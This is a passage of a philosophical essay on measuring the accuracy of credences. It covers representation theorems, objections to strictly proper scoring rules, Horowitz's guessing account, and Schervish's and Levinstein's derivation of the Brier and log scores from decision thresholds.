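If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Any two assignments that do this differ only in their zero point and unit, so the scale is cardinal.

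Decision theorists defend most of the axioms by pointing to what people choose. Anyone who must take one of two options will take one, which gives totality. Transitivity is supported by the fact that a trader could take all the money of someone with circular preferences by selling them one swap after another. Continuity is supported by the fact that people cross busy streets for small rewards, so they don't treat even death as infinitely bad. These defenses don't help a puritan, who thinks it doesn't matter which credences anyone would choose to have.

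### Chemistry and Taft's moustache

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler first discuss totality, the requirement that any two people's beliefs be comparable in overall accuracy. In their example, Alison doubts that most elements are metals but strongly believes that US President William Howard Taft wore a handlebar moustache. Bill is confident about the metals and doubts the moustache. Both propositions are true, so Bill is closer to the truth about chemistry and Alison is closer about Taft. Totality requires that one of them be more accurate overall, or that they be equally accurate.

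The question is like asking how far Berlin is from Paris and London. The natural answer is a pair of distances. A travelling salesperson might have a reason to add them, but that reason would come from the salesperson's plans. Similarly, combining Alison's two errors requires a judgement about how much chemistry matters compared with Taft. Weighting the errors equally is also a judgement about importance. Giving more weight to propositions that explain more doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to compare how much particle physics explains with how much theories of spacetime explain, and the two explain different things.

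Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler borrow a test for equal accuracy from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Suppose that Alison's credences in a truth of mechanics and a truth of genetics are 0.4 and 0.6, and Bill's are 0.6 and 0.4. Carole's are 0.4 and 0.61, so she is slightly more accurate than Alison. If Alison and Bill were equally accurate, Carole would also have to be more accurate than Bill, and that isn't obvious. The Brier score does treat Alison and Bill as equally accurate, with a loss of 0.52 each, and Carole as more accurate than both, with a loss of 0.512.

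Hesitation is weak evidence, though. Someone who can't tell which of two boxes is heavier will still be unsure after a friend adds a gram to one of them, even though both boxes have definite weights. A balance would show which box is heavier, but no similar test can show whether Bill or Carole is more accurate until someone has fixed how to trade accuracy on one proposition against accuracy on the other.

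Even without trade-offs between propositions, sets of credences can be partially ordered by accuracy. One set is more accurate than another if it is at least as close to the truth on every proposition and closer on at least one. This ordering is too weak even for the dominance argument. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have a lower Brier total than 0.6 and 0.6, whether or not it rains, because their smaller error on the false proposition outweighs their larger error on the true one. Without that trade-off, neither pair is more accurate in either case. The objection to totality therefore threatens the dominance argument as well as arguments from expected accuracy. As Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler acknowledge, the objection has no force when there is only one proposition.

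### Majorities and totals

One way to avoid weights is to call one person more accurate than another if the first is closer to the truth on most propositions. The table gives three people's credences in three true propositions.

| | First | Second | Third | Brier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.06 |
| Bill | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.88 |
| Carole | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1.02 |

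Bill is more accurate than Alison on the first two propositions, Carole is more accurate than Bill on the last two, and Alison is more accurate than Carole on the first and third. Comparing people by counting the propositions on which each is more accurate therefore violates transitivity, as majority voting can.

Adding up losses removes the cycle from the ranking. The Brier, log and absolute-value totals all put Bill first, Carole second and Alison last. But a total requires the sizes of the losses, which a representation theorem was meant to provide. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler grant these sizes for the sake of argument, but claim that the totals then violate independence.

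To apply independence, they need something that corresponds to a lottery. Their first candidate is an intermediate state of belief, a weighted average of two people's credences. In their example, propositions p and q are both true, and Alison's and Bill's credences are each averaged with Carole's, which get 24/25 of the weight.

| Credences | p | q | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
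| Bill | 1/4 | 1/2 | 13/16 = 0.8125 |
| Carole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/25 Alison, 24/25 Carole | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9802 |
| 1/25 Bill, 24/25 Carole | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.9613 |

Alison is more accurate than Bill, so independence requires her mixture to be more accurate than his, but it is less accurate. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler note that similar reversals occur under every strictly proper scoring rule.

### Is a mixture of credences a lottery?

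The reversal depends on treating the mixture as a lottery, but a lottery would leave someone with either Alison's credences or Carole's, never an average of the two. The expected Brier loss of that lottery is 0.625/25 + 24/25 = 0.985, compared with 0.8125/25 + 24/25 = 0.9925 for the lottery between Bill's credences and Carole's. The lottery with Alison's credences still has the lower expected loss, as independence requires.

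Averaging the credences gives a lower loss than the lottery, because the Brier score is a squared distance. The reduction is (1/25)(24/25) times the squared distance between the two sets of credences. It is 0.0048 for Alison and 0.0312 for Bill, whose credences are further from Carole's. The difference between these reductions accounts for the whole reversal.

Treating mixtures as lotteries would also have the strange consequence of ruling out every strictly proper score that adds up losses over several propositions. With additive scores, mixtures satisfy independence only if each loss is linear in the credence, and no linear loss is strictly proper. The absolute-value score is linear, and it preserves the order in this case, giving Alison and Bill totals of 1 and 1.25 and their mixtures 1 and 1.01. A defender of proper scores therefore has good reason to reject the analogy, and the case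 adds little to the argument against those scores.

Another problem with mixtures, more serious for the puritan, is that they presuppose that credences have definite numerical values. Suppose that one person thinks p less likely than its negation, a second thinks them equally likely, and a third thinks p more likely. We could represent the first person by a credence of 1/3 in p and the third by either 0.6 or 0.75, since both fit "more likely". The halfway mixture of the first and third is then about 0.47 if we use 0.6, and about 0.54 if we use 0.75. If p is true, the first mixture is less accurate than the second person's credence of 0.5, and the other is more accurate.

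Some axioms for comparisons of likelihood give each belief a unique number. But according to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, the standard axioms already entail that credences obey the laws of probability. Anyone who accepts them therefore doesn't need an accuracy argument for probabilism.

### Lotteries over credences and worlds

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler admit that a lottery need not be a belief, just as a lottery with fruit as prizes need not be a fruit. Each prize could be a set of credences paired with a world in which to hold them. They imagine an experimenter who shows someone a red or a green apple and uses the lighting to control what the person believes about its colour. The person's choices between such lotteries would reveal their preferences, but a puritan needs a fact about which lottery is more accurate.

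Their own example is too easy. It compares a steady credence of 3/5 that the apple is red with an even chance of either being certain that it is red when it is, or being certain that it isn't red when it isn't. The second option gives perfect accuracy either way, so it is better under any measure.

For a harder case, suppose a proposition is true, and compare a sure credence of 0.35 in it with a coin toss between credences of 1 and 0.1. The coin toss has a lower expected loss than the sure credence under the Brier score (0.405 versus 0.42), but a higher one under the log score (1.15 versus 1.05). If there were a fact about which option is more accurate, it would help decide between the two rules. If we were measuring preferences, a person's choice would show which option they preferred. But we can't find out which option is more accurate by calculating expected loss, because the calculation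 assumes one of the scales in dispute.

Whether continuity holds depends on the scoring rule. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) notes that the log measure can give an infinite loss even when someone has only finitely many opinions. For credences of 1, 0.5 and 0 in a truth, continuity requires some lottery between 1 and 0 to be better than a certain credence of 0.5. No such lottery exists under the log score, because any chance of credence 0 makes the expected loss infinite. The Brier score avoids this problem if credences lie between 0 and 1 and there are finitely many propositions.

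Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that accuracy arguments often try to prove that rational credences have limits, and so can't assume this at the start. They also doubt that rationality requires continuity, and they complain that puritans need it but have no purely epistemic argument for it. Of the four axioms, though, continuity seems the easiest for a defender of the Brier score to accept as an idealization.

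### Why expected inaccuracy needs more than an order

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and considers moving to 1. The move would improve accuracy if it rains and reduce it if it stays dry. People can agree on both comparisons and still disagree about whether the move would increase expected accuracy.

| | Improvement if it rains | Reduction if it stays dry | Expected change in loss |
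|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = +0.09 |
| Absolute value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.30 = −0.12 |

The move lowers expected loss only if the reduction in accuracy in dry weather is less than 7/3 times the improvement in rain. The reduction is 5.7 times the improvement under the Brier score and equal to it under the absolute-value score. Such ratios of differences are meaningful on a cardinal scale but not on an ordinal one. The ratio also requires comparing accuracy across worlds, because the improvement and the reduction occur in different weather.

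Even with a cardinal scale, strict propriety is only a mathematical property, and we need a further principle to connect expected values to what a person should think. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call this the bridge principle. Under this principle, if b represents a person's beliefs and U represents their epistemic values, they ought to value one state of belief above another exactly when its expected value, calculated with b and U, is higher.

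They derive the bridge principle in two steps. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 that a coin will land heads. To this person, any set of credences c is like a lottery with a 1/3 chance of holding c in a world with heads and a 2/3 chance of holding c in a world with tails. First, they require the person to rank sets of credences as they rank the corresponding lotteries. Second, they assume that the person's rankings of lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then yields the bridge principle. Without the axioms, a person could rank one lottery above another that has a higher expected value, so a strictly proper score would give them no reason to keep their own credences.

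Other representation theorems do little to avoid these problems. Any theorem that yields a single numerical measure requires totality and transitivity, because any two numbers are comparable and their order is transitive. The theorem for length avoids lotteries but requires an operation like joining rods, and it is hard to see what joining two beliefs would be. Some theorems for preferences drop totality, but they yield a range of utility functions, which can differ on which option has the higher expected value. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler mention that Pettigrew has defended the bridge principle with a different argument, and they answer that no purely epistemic argument supports the additivity it assumes.

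### Replies

Few philosophers have answered this argument directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic utility, revised in October 2023, calls it the "numerical representability objection" and reports no reply, although it names two philosophers who responded to Oddie's objection about the flag of Suriname. The closest replies come from views that defenders of accuracy hold for other reasons.

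Joyce suggests that accuracy is vague and that we should accept whatever holds under every way of making it precise. On this view, Carole is more accurate than Alison in the mechanics and genetics case, but there may be no fact about whether she is more accurate than Bill. We can still accept strict propriety if every precise version has it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that a precise version need not use real numbers, since degrees of inaccuracy could belong to any ordered set. They add that agreement between versions doesn't show that there is a common quantity. Two people may both prefer oranges to apples, one for taste and the other for health, even if there is no such thing as distance from the best fruit.

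Joyce's approach seems right about how to handle disagreement. It requires less than a single scale, but it still needs a list of acceptable scores. If the list includes the absolute-value score, then not every score on it is strictly proper, so excluding the absolute-value score requires a separate argument.

Pettigrew (2016) drops the demand for a single measure in a different way, by allowing an agent to "adopt as her own subjective inaccuracy measure" any measure that is additive, continuous and strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that if accuracy depends on the individual's interests, the theory reduces to ordinary decision theory.

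That overstates the concession, because people can differ in how they value truth without valuing anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about plain belief, in which a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W. Believing a proposition then has positive expected value when a person's credence in it exceeds W/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold is 2/3, and with R = 2 and W = 3, it is 0.6. If two people both have a credence of 0.65, the one with the first threshold should suspend judgement and the one with the second should believe, though neither values a belief for being comforting. Still, Pettigrew's view does require giving up the claim that a number measures how inaccurate someone is, independently of who is measuring. Two people with different proper measures could disagree about which of two forecasters was more accurate, and neither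 would be mistaken.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, offer a reason to let expected accuracy guide belief. They start from a case by Hilary Greaves. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − 0.5x. If x is 1, each has an even chance of coming out, so Emily's best credences about the ten are 0.5, and her total Brier loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could make x 0, all ten would be sure to come out. She could then be certain that they would, and her only loss would be 1, for the first child.

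Greaves concluded that an accuracy-based theory would require Emily to deny that there is a child in front of her, though she plainly sees one. Konek and Levinstein distinguish adopting credences, which is an act, from having them, which is a state. They judge acts by whether they make the world fit our desires, and beliefs by whether they fit the world. Taking the bribe is a good way for Emily to gain accuracy. But her state afterwards is irrational, because she knows she would be more accurate if she kept her ten other credences and also believed that the child in front of her was there.

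This draws on a general theory that rational preferences, whether about acts or beliefs, follow a person's best estimates of value. If epistemic value is accuracy, something close to the bridge principle follows without any appeal to what people would pay or choose. The theory motivates the principle better than Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think puritans can. But an estimate must be of some quantity, and the idea that beliefs should fit the world doesn't determine how much worse one misfit is than another.

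### What valuing accuracy alone permits

Even if the quantity exists, it might not be strictly proper. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue this in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* by comparing the ways teachers mark tests. A teacher who gives a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise encourages guessing. A teacher who also deducts a point for each wrong answer discourages guessing, which may suit the training of doctors. Others ask students how sure they are, and when a student claims to be very sure, they might give two points for a right answer and deduct five for a wrong one. All these teachers want accurate answers, but their rules differ because each also has a further aim, such as encouraging caution or self-knowledge.

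Daoust and Côté-Bouchard then consider two ways to score a credence. The "liberal" rule raises its distance from the truth to the power 3/2, and the "conservative" rule raises it to the power 3. Both give a better score to a credence that is closer to the truth. Neither is strictly proper, as the die example showed for the same two powers. If someone knows that a proposition has a 0.7 chance of being true, the credence with the lowest expected loss is about 0.84 under the liberal rule and 0.60 under the conservative one. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard conclude that philosophers who hold that accuracy is the only epistemic value have no grounds for insisting on proper rules.

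One objection is that tests are designed to find out what students know, whereas an inaccuracy measure is supposed to capture what accuracy is. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that even if we know exactly what a student knows, we still have to choose how to mark the student. Everyone agrees that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is more accurate than a credence of 0.7, but this doesn't determine what score each should get.

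A defender of proper rules can object that the liberal rule drives a person's credence to certainty without any new evidence. Someone who moves from 0.7 to 0.84 and calculates again will find that 0.97 now has the lowest expected loss, and after that something closer still to 1. Under the conservative rule, their credence sinks towards 0.5. This drift is a serious defect, but Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would ask why. If the answer is that beliefs should be stable, or that people should trust their own beliefs, then stability or self-trust is a second value alongside accuracy.

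Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also question whether intuition favours proper rules. Suppose three propositions are true. One weather channel gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives 1, 1 and 0.1. The first channel counts as more accurate because its Brier total is lower (0.77 against 0.81), yet they would rather watch the second. Their dilemma is a problem for anyone who claims that accuracy is the only aim, but not for engineers who want to read a model's stated confidence as a probability. Those engineers already have a further aim, which a strictly proper rule serves.

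### Guesses instead of scores

In *Guesswork*, a forthcoming book whose central chapters appeared online in August 2026, Horowitz (2026) tries to explain accuracy without starting from a score. The account uses forced choices between two propositions, where the only aim is to pick a true one. A person's credences license guessing the proposition in which they have more credence, or either one if the credences are equal. A choice counts only if exactly one of the two propositions is true. Credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses in the choices that count, and inaccurate insofar as they license false ones.

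The account also covers conditional credences. Someone who is 80% confident that a friend's pet is a cat, and 20% that it is a lizard, should still guess "lizard" when supposing that the pet is green. That guess counts only if the pet really is green.

A guess depends on which of two credences is higher, so a person's guesses depend only on the order of their credences. Suppose Tim has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, Jim has 0.6 and 0.4, and neither has any other opinions. Horowitz accepts that if it rains, their guesses give no reason to call Tim more accurate, because both make the same correct guess. In another example, Very Lucky Matthew is often less than certain of truths, but happens to have more credence in every truth than in any falsehood. Horowitz accepts that his guesses are as good as those of someone who knows everything.

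AUROC, one of the usual measures for language models, works in much the same way. Suppose each proposition has the form "this answer is correct" and a tie counts as half. Then, of the questions that count, AUROC is the share on which the credences license a true guess. Very Lucky Matthew would score 1. The guessing account can use more information than AUROC does if it includes the propositions' negations. Halver, the invented model that halved its confidences, gives 0.45 to answers that are right nine times in ten, so it would guess that they are wrong. Sorter, which gives them 0.9, would guess that they are right.

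Horowitz recovers the idea that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is more accurate than 0.6 by considering the two numbers apart from any particular person. She pairs each with every possible credence in some falsehood. If that credence is 0.7, for example, then 0.8 licenses a true guess and 0.6 a false one, and 0.6 does not do better at any other value. This orders credences in a single proposition, but it gives no way to weigh a gain on one proposition against a loss on another, so Alison and Bill still can't be ranked on chemistry and Taft.

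The account can also explain why people should prefer their own credences, but only with a strong assumption. Suppose someone must choose which credences to take into an exam made up of forced choices between propositions. The chosen credences must lead to the guesses that look best to them now, so they must rank propositions in the same order as their current credences. This ranking fixes the exact numbers only if they have other propositions with credences at every level. If their credence is 0.8 in rain and 0.7 in another proposition, taking 0.65 for rain into the exam would make them choose the other proposition, which they now think is less likely. If they had no proposition with a credence between 0.65 and 0.8, the change would make no difference. Horowitz suggests that possible coins with every degree of bias could supply the propositions needed.

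Without them, the account moves back towards the absolute-value score. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.8 in a proposition and will compare it with another that has the opposite truth-value. Suppose also that their credence in the other is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. They expect to guess correctly which is true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Raising the first credence to 0.9 increases this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and certainty gives 0.8. In general, the probability is one minus the expected absolute-value loss, so people can increase it by exaggerating their credences.

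Gabrielle Kerbel, in unpublished work that Horowitz describes, derives a strictly proper score by comparing credences with coins of known bias. Someone with credence x in P must guess either that P is true or that a coin will land heads, and they guess P if x is higher than the coin's chance of heads. Suppose every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If P is true, they guess wrong only when the coin's chance of heads is above x and it lands tails, which has an overall probability of (1 − x)²/2. If P is false, guessing P rather than heads lowers their overall probability of guessing correctly by x²/2. These losses are exactly half the Brier losses, which are (1 − x)² when P is true and x² when it is false.

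Here the scores have a plain meaning, since each is the number of correct guesses lost. But the method gives the Brier score because it assumes that every bias is equally likely. If more of the coins have biases near 0 and 1, the same method gives a different strictly proper rule, so the rule depends on which coins the examiner chooses.

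## Deriving the scale from the decisions a credence guides

Alice has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Levinstein gives her these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is x, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −x − 2(1 − x) = x − 2, and leaving it has −4x. She does best to carry it when x is at least 0.4. Her decision depends only on whether her credence reaches that threshold, so she carries the umbrella and gets the same result at 0.41 as at 0.99.

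If it rains, Alice loses at least 1 whatever she does, so her credence can harm her only through the extra loss from choosing wrongly. That extra loss is 3 if she leaves the umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she carries it and it stays dry. Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.4. Other yes-or-no decisions that depend on one proposition have the same form. The loss is t for acting if the proposition is false and 1 − t for not acting if it is true, with both multiplied by the stakes, which are 5 for Alice. With credence x, the expected loss before multiplying by the stakes is (1 − x)t for acting and x(1 − t) for not acting, so a person should act when x is at least t.

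The unit of epistemic error could instead come from practical value. Even if purely epistemic value has no numerical scale, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue, practical value has one for anyone whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The loss of a credence could then be the utility that such a person should expect to lose by relying on it.

### Averaging over thresholds

People seldom know in advance which decisions they will base on a credence. Alice might expect someone to offer her a bet on rain but not know the price. Levinstein therefore gives each threshold t a weight m(t), which is the probability density of her facing that threshold multiplied by the expected stakes if she does. A hand of blackjack has the same odds at a $1 table and a $1,000 table, but the hand at the $1,000 table should get a thousand times the weight.

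If the proposition is true, a person with credence x wrongly fails to act at every threshold above x, and loses 1 − t each time. If it is false, they wrongly act at every threshold up to x, and lose t each time. Adding up these costs gives

loss if true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt

loss if false = ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt.

Schervish (1989) used this connection to compare forecasters in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. The method covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits the method with one of the earliest meaningful interpretations of the units of miscalibration.

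To see why every such loss is proper, suppose that someone's credence is p but they decide as if it were some higher number x. Their choices change only at thresholds between p and x, where they now act. At each of these, they expect to pay (1 − p)t for acting and to save p(1 − t), the cost of not acting. The difference is t − p, so the expected extra loss is

∫ₚˣ (t − p) m(t) dt.

This is never negative, because t is at least p throughout the range. If x is below p, the same reasoning gives the integral of (p − t)m(t) from x to p, which is also never negative. So no credence has a lower expected loss than p.

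Strict propriety also requires that every interval of thresholds have some weight. If Alice were certain never to face a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, she could move her credence from 0.7 to 0.9 without raising her expected loss. With a weight of 1 throughout, the same move raises her expected loss by 0.02.

The theorem also works in the other direction. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof for smooth losses. Let L₁(x) be the loss if the proposition is true and L₀(x) the loss if it is false. Under a strictly proper rule, expected loss is lowest at x = p, so its slope there must be zero:

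p L₁′(p) + (1 − p) L₀′(p) = 0.

Rearranging gives −L₁′(p)/(1 − p) = L₀′(p)/p. If we call this common value m(p), integrating the two slopes recovers Schervish's formulas. Schervish's general version also allows a single threshold to have positive weight, as when Alice knows that the umbrella is her only decision.

This explains what is wrong with the absolute-value score, which earlier arguments struggled to exclude. Its slopes are −1 and 1, so the two sides of the equation are 1/(1 − p) and 1/p. These agree only at one half, so no mixture of decisions with consistent stakes produces the score. At a threshold of 0.8, it penalizes a failure to act as if the stakes were 5, and a mistaken act as if they were 1.25. Someone with a credence of 0.7 should not act at this threshold, but with these unequal stakes, their expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.70 if they don't act and 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.25 =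 0.30 if they do. The score therefore rewards them for reporting a higher credence than they have.

*A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2026) shows that a proper rule's losses for truths determine its losses for falsehoods, except for a constant and a possible extra penalty for certainty in a falsehood. For example, if the loss for truths is the absolute-value loss of 1 − x, the loss for falsehoods must be −ln(1 − x) − x, plus any constant. With a constant of zero, the loss for a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood is about 3.6, compared with 0.99 under the absolute-value rule.

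### Two weights, two scores

With m(t) = 1, the integrals give

loss if true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²/2

loss if false = ∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2,

which is half the Brier score. With m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they give

loss if true = ∫ₓ¹ (1/t) dt = −ln x

loss if false = ∫₀ˣ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − x),

which is the log score.

One of Levinstein's examples expresses the Brier score in dollars. A ticket pays $2 if it rains, and its price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2. Someone with a credence of 0.7 buys the ticket if it costs less than $1.40. If it stays dry, there was a 0.7 chance that they bought the ticket, at an average price of $0.70, so their expected loss is $0.49. If it rains, there was a 0.3 chance that they turned it down, missing an average profit of $0.30, so their expected loss is $0.09. These losses equal the Brier scores of the 70% forecast at the start.

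The calculation uses the credence only to determine whether the person buys at a given price. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this fact to grade a system whose probabilities are hidden. The evaluator picks a threshold and learns only whether the probability reaches it. With suitable weighting, these yes-or-no answers give an unbiased estimate of the average score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the identity for the log score in a betting game. For one way of averaging forecasts, the shortfall in log score was 0.0891 bits per round, which matched the sum of the extra losses from decisions at every threshold.

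The table shows the weight that each score gives to three thresholds, relative to its weight at 0.5.

| Score | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Spherical | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The log score suits someone who expects many important decisions at extreme thresholds, such as whether to take an action that is worthwhile only if a proposition is almost certain. The spherical score suits someone whose decisions mostly depend on whether a proposition is more likely true than false. The log score can fit a real person only approximately, though, because the integral of the weight m is the expected stakes, which are infinite for the log score.

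The Brier and log scores ranked forecasters A and B differently, and someone using their forecasts can make different choices depending on which forecaster they follow. Both propositions were true. A gave them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.99, and B gave 0.3 to each. On the first proposition, B's forecast leads to a better choice at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.3. On the second, A's does at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.99. Thresholds below 0.1 account for 59% of A's disadvantage on the first proposition under the log score, compared with 32% under the Brier score. A user who never acts on a probability below 0.1 can ignore those thresholds, but they may matter most to someone guarding against unlikely disasters.

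### Savage's menu of bets

The statistician L. J. Savage had already connected scores with choices in a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities. In his theory, a scoring rule is like a menu of bets. Each possible report x corresponds to a bet that pays one amount if the proposition is true and another if it is false.

The expected payoff of each bet is a straight line when plotted against a person's credence p. The highest line at each p gives the best expected payoff, and these highest points form a convex curve, one whose slope never decreases. Under a proper rule, the line for report x touches the curve at p = x. Someone with credence p who reports x has an expected payoff equal to the height of that line at p, so the gap between the line and the curve at p is the expected payoff they lose by reporting x instead of p.

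*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* shows that the second derivative of this curve is Schervish's weight. For the Brier score as a reward, the curve is −p(1 − p), whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) accordingly interprets this curvature as the density of future decision problems. Where the curve bends sharply, small errors in a credence change either many choices or important ones.

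Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, examines the last section of Savage's paper, which is about practice. One example in that section is a geologist's opinion about how much oil a well will yield. A company could learn this opinion by offering the geologist shares in the well at various prices. But if the company drills only when the geologist is optimistic, it never tests a pessimistic opinion. Savage saw the same problem with surgery that doctors decide against and students whom a college rejects.

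Larger payments encourage an expert to think harder, but they also distort the answer if the expert's utility isn't proportional to money. Suppose the payment is $1 minus the Brier score, and the expert's utility is the square root of the payment. An expert with a credence of 0.7 then does best to report about 0.65. Savage hoped that small or symbolic payments would avoid this. *Dual Scoring* describes another remedy, which Savage called "probability currencies". The expert earns chances of winning a prize instead of money, which in theory elicits honest reports even from people who dislike risk.

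The problem is worse for very small probabilities. If the Brier score is paid in dollars and an event has a probability of one in a million, reporting one in a thousand adds only about a ten-thousandth of a cent to the expected penalty. Making the error expensive would require enormous payments, and Savage thought the distortions these would cause would be impossible to overcome.

Savage also gave a rough rule for choosing between experts, which is to employ the one whose earlier opinions would have earned you the most on average if you had relied on them in your own decisions. This comes close to the pragmatic measure of accuracy, with one person's decisions determining the weights. Savage did not think the rule was objective, and called it silly when you have little direct experience of the experts.

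The rule also measures only the value of adopting an expert's opinions, which can differ from the value of hearing them. An expert who always gives a tiny probability to what actually happens would be as useful as an omniscient one, because a listener could reverse every forecast. Savage called such an expert a "perfect fool". Levinstein makes the same point with an example in which Bob is certain of every falsehood. Alice expects Bob to be completely inaccurate, but she expects to be completely accurate herself after talking to him.

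### Why proper rules, and which one

Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to answer two questions that are hard to settle by thinking about accuracy alone. The first is why a scoring rule should be proper. On this account, people who maximize expected utility and value credences by the decisions they lead to will score them with a proper rule, so propriety isn't an extra demand on a measure of closeness. The rule will be strictly proper if they can't rule out any range of thresholds.

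The best proper rule to use can vary by proposition. Levinstein considers the chance that a house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 could determine whether the owner should buy an expensive insurance policy, so the log score is a good approximation in that range. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million will change nothing the owner does, so the weight should fall near zero, where the log score's weight keeps rising. For rain, the decisions are about umbrellas, picnics and baseball tickets, and the spherical score fits better. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents' forecasts of their own success with a lopsided weight that peaks at a threshold of 0.25, and the same integral can supply training rewards.

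The decisions someone expects to face can also determine how much one proposition matters compared with another. Alison was closer to the truth about Taft's moustache and Bill was closer about chemistry, but the idea of accuracy alone didn't determine how to combine their errors. For someone about to work in a laboratory, the chemistry matters more. Levinstein adds up the losses from bets on each proposition, giving more weight to propositions on which more will depend.

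The numbers then affect behaviour. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her baseball team will win tonight. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or consult a source with a 20% chance of revealing the result and an 80% chance of telling her nothing. The table shows her expected loss after each option.

| Evidence | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Who is pitching | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
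| 20% chance of the result | 0.2000 | 0.555 |

Under the Brier score, she should find out who is pitching. Under the log score, she should take the chance of learning the result, because certainty is especially valuable for decisions at extreme thresholds. If she were offered the $2 ticket at a random price, but it paid out on a win instead of rain, the pitcher's name would be worth 6.25 cents to her and the chance of learning the result 5 cents. These values are differences in expected loss, so an ordinal scale could not provide them.

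Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. Suppose Alice would adopt Carol's credence if she heard it, and would do the same with Bob's. She knows that Carol's will be 0.8 or 0.2, and that Bob's will be 0.6 or 0.4. She expects Carol to be more accurate under every strictly proper rule.

### What the practical scale assumes

The argument assumes that people already have coherent credences and numerical utilities. It therefore can't supply the premise missing from Joyce's argument for probabilism, which was meant to show why credences should be coherent. Levinstein supports coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone with incoherent credences would accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Anyone persuaded by the Dutch book argument doesn't need a separate argument for coherence based on accuracy.

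Levinstein also assumes that neither the person's credence nor their action affects whether the proposition is true, and that people don't value beliefs for their own sake. The first assumption excludes Greaves's case, in which children read Emily's mind before deciding whether to come out of the summerhouse. The second excludes the comfort a person gets from believing that their colleagues are friendly.

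A more basic problem is that the size of an error now depends on which decisions someone expects to make. If Alice learns that the umbrella is the only decision she will base on her credence in rain, all the weight moves to 0.4. Her rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, and she has no practical reason to prefer an honest 0.7 to 0.99. The rule is strictly proper only while she is uncertain about her future decisions. That uncertainty can be hard to quantify, and *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) studies how to choose a proper loss when the distribution of thresholds is unknown.

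It can also be unclear which proposition a decision is a bet on. Someone might carry an umbrella for rain or snow, so the bet is on "rain or snow". But if they would leave it at home in light rain, the bet is on something narrower. Different ways of dividing the possibilities give different scores. Levinstein has no general rule for how finely to divide them, though he leans towards the finest division that the person can keep in mind.

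### The purely epistemic reply

A philosopher who thinks that accuracy matters for its own sake can accept the theorem but deny that Levinstein's total measures accuracy. Few people will ever bet on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so errors about it have almost no weight in the total. Yet someone who is certain of a falsehood about the sand seems just as inaccurate as someone who is certain of one about rain. On this view, the total measures how useful accuracy is to a particular person.

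Levinstein replies that the measure is still epistemic in a derivative sense, because it assigns a value to a credence before the person has any particular purpose for it. Some philosophers would deny that there is anything else to measure, since they think beliefs make sense only through their effects on action. But Levinstein allows that there may be a satisfactory account of proper rules that doesn't rely on practical considerations.

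The objection about the Sahara seems right to me as a point about the word "accuracy", but it is less helpful for finding a scale. For a single proposition, both sides can agree on how to rank credences without any weights, because a credence closer to the truth never leads to a worse choice at any threshold. They disagree about what determines how much worse one credence is than another.

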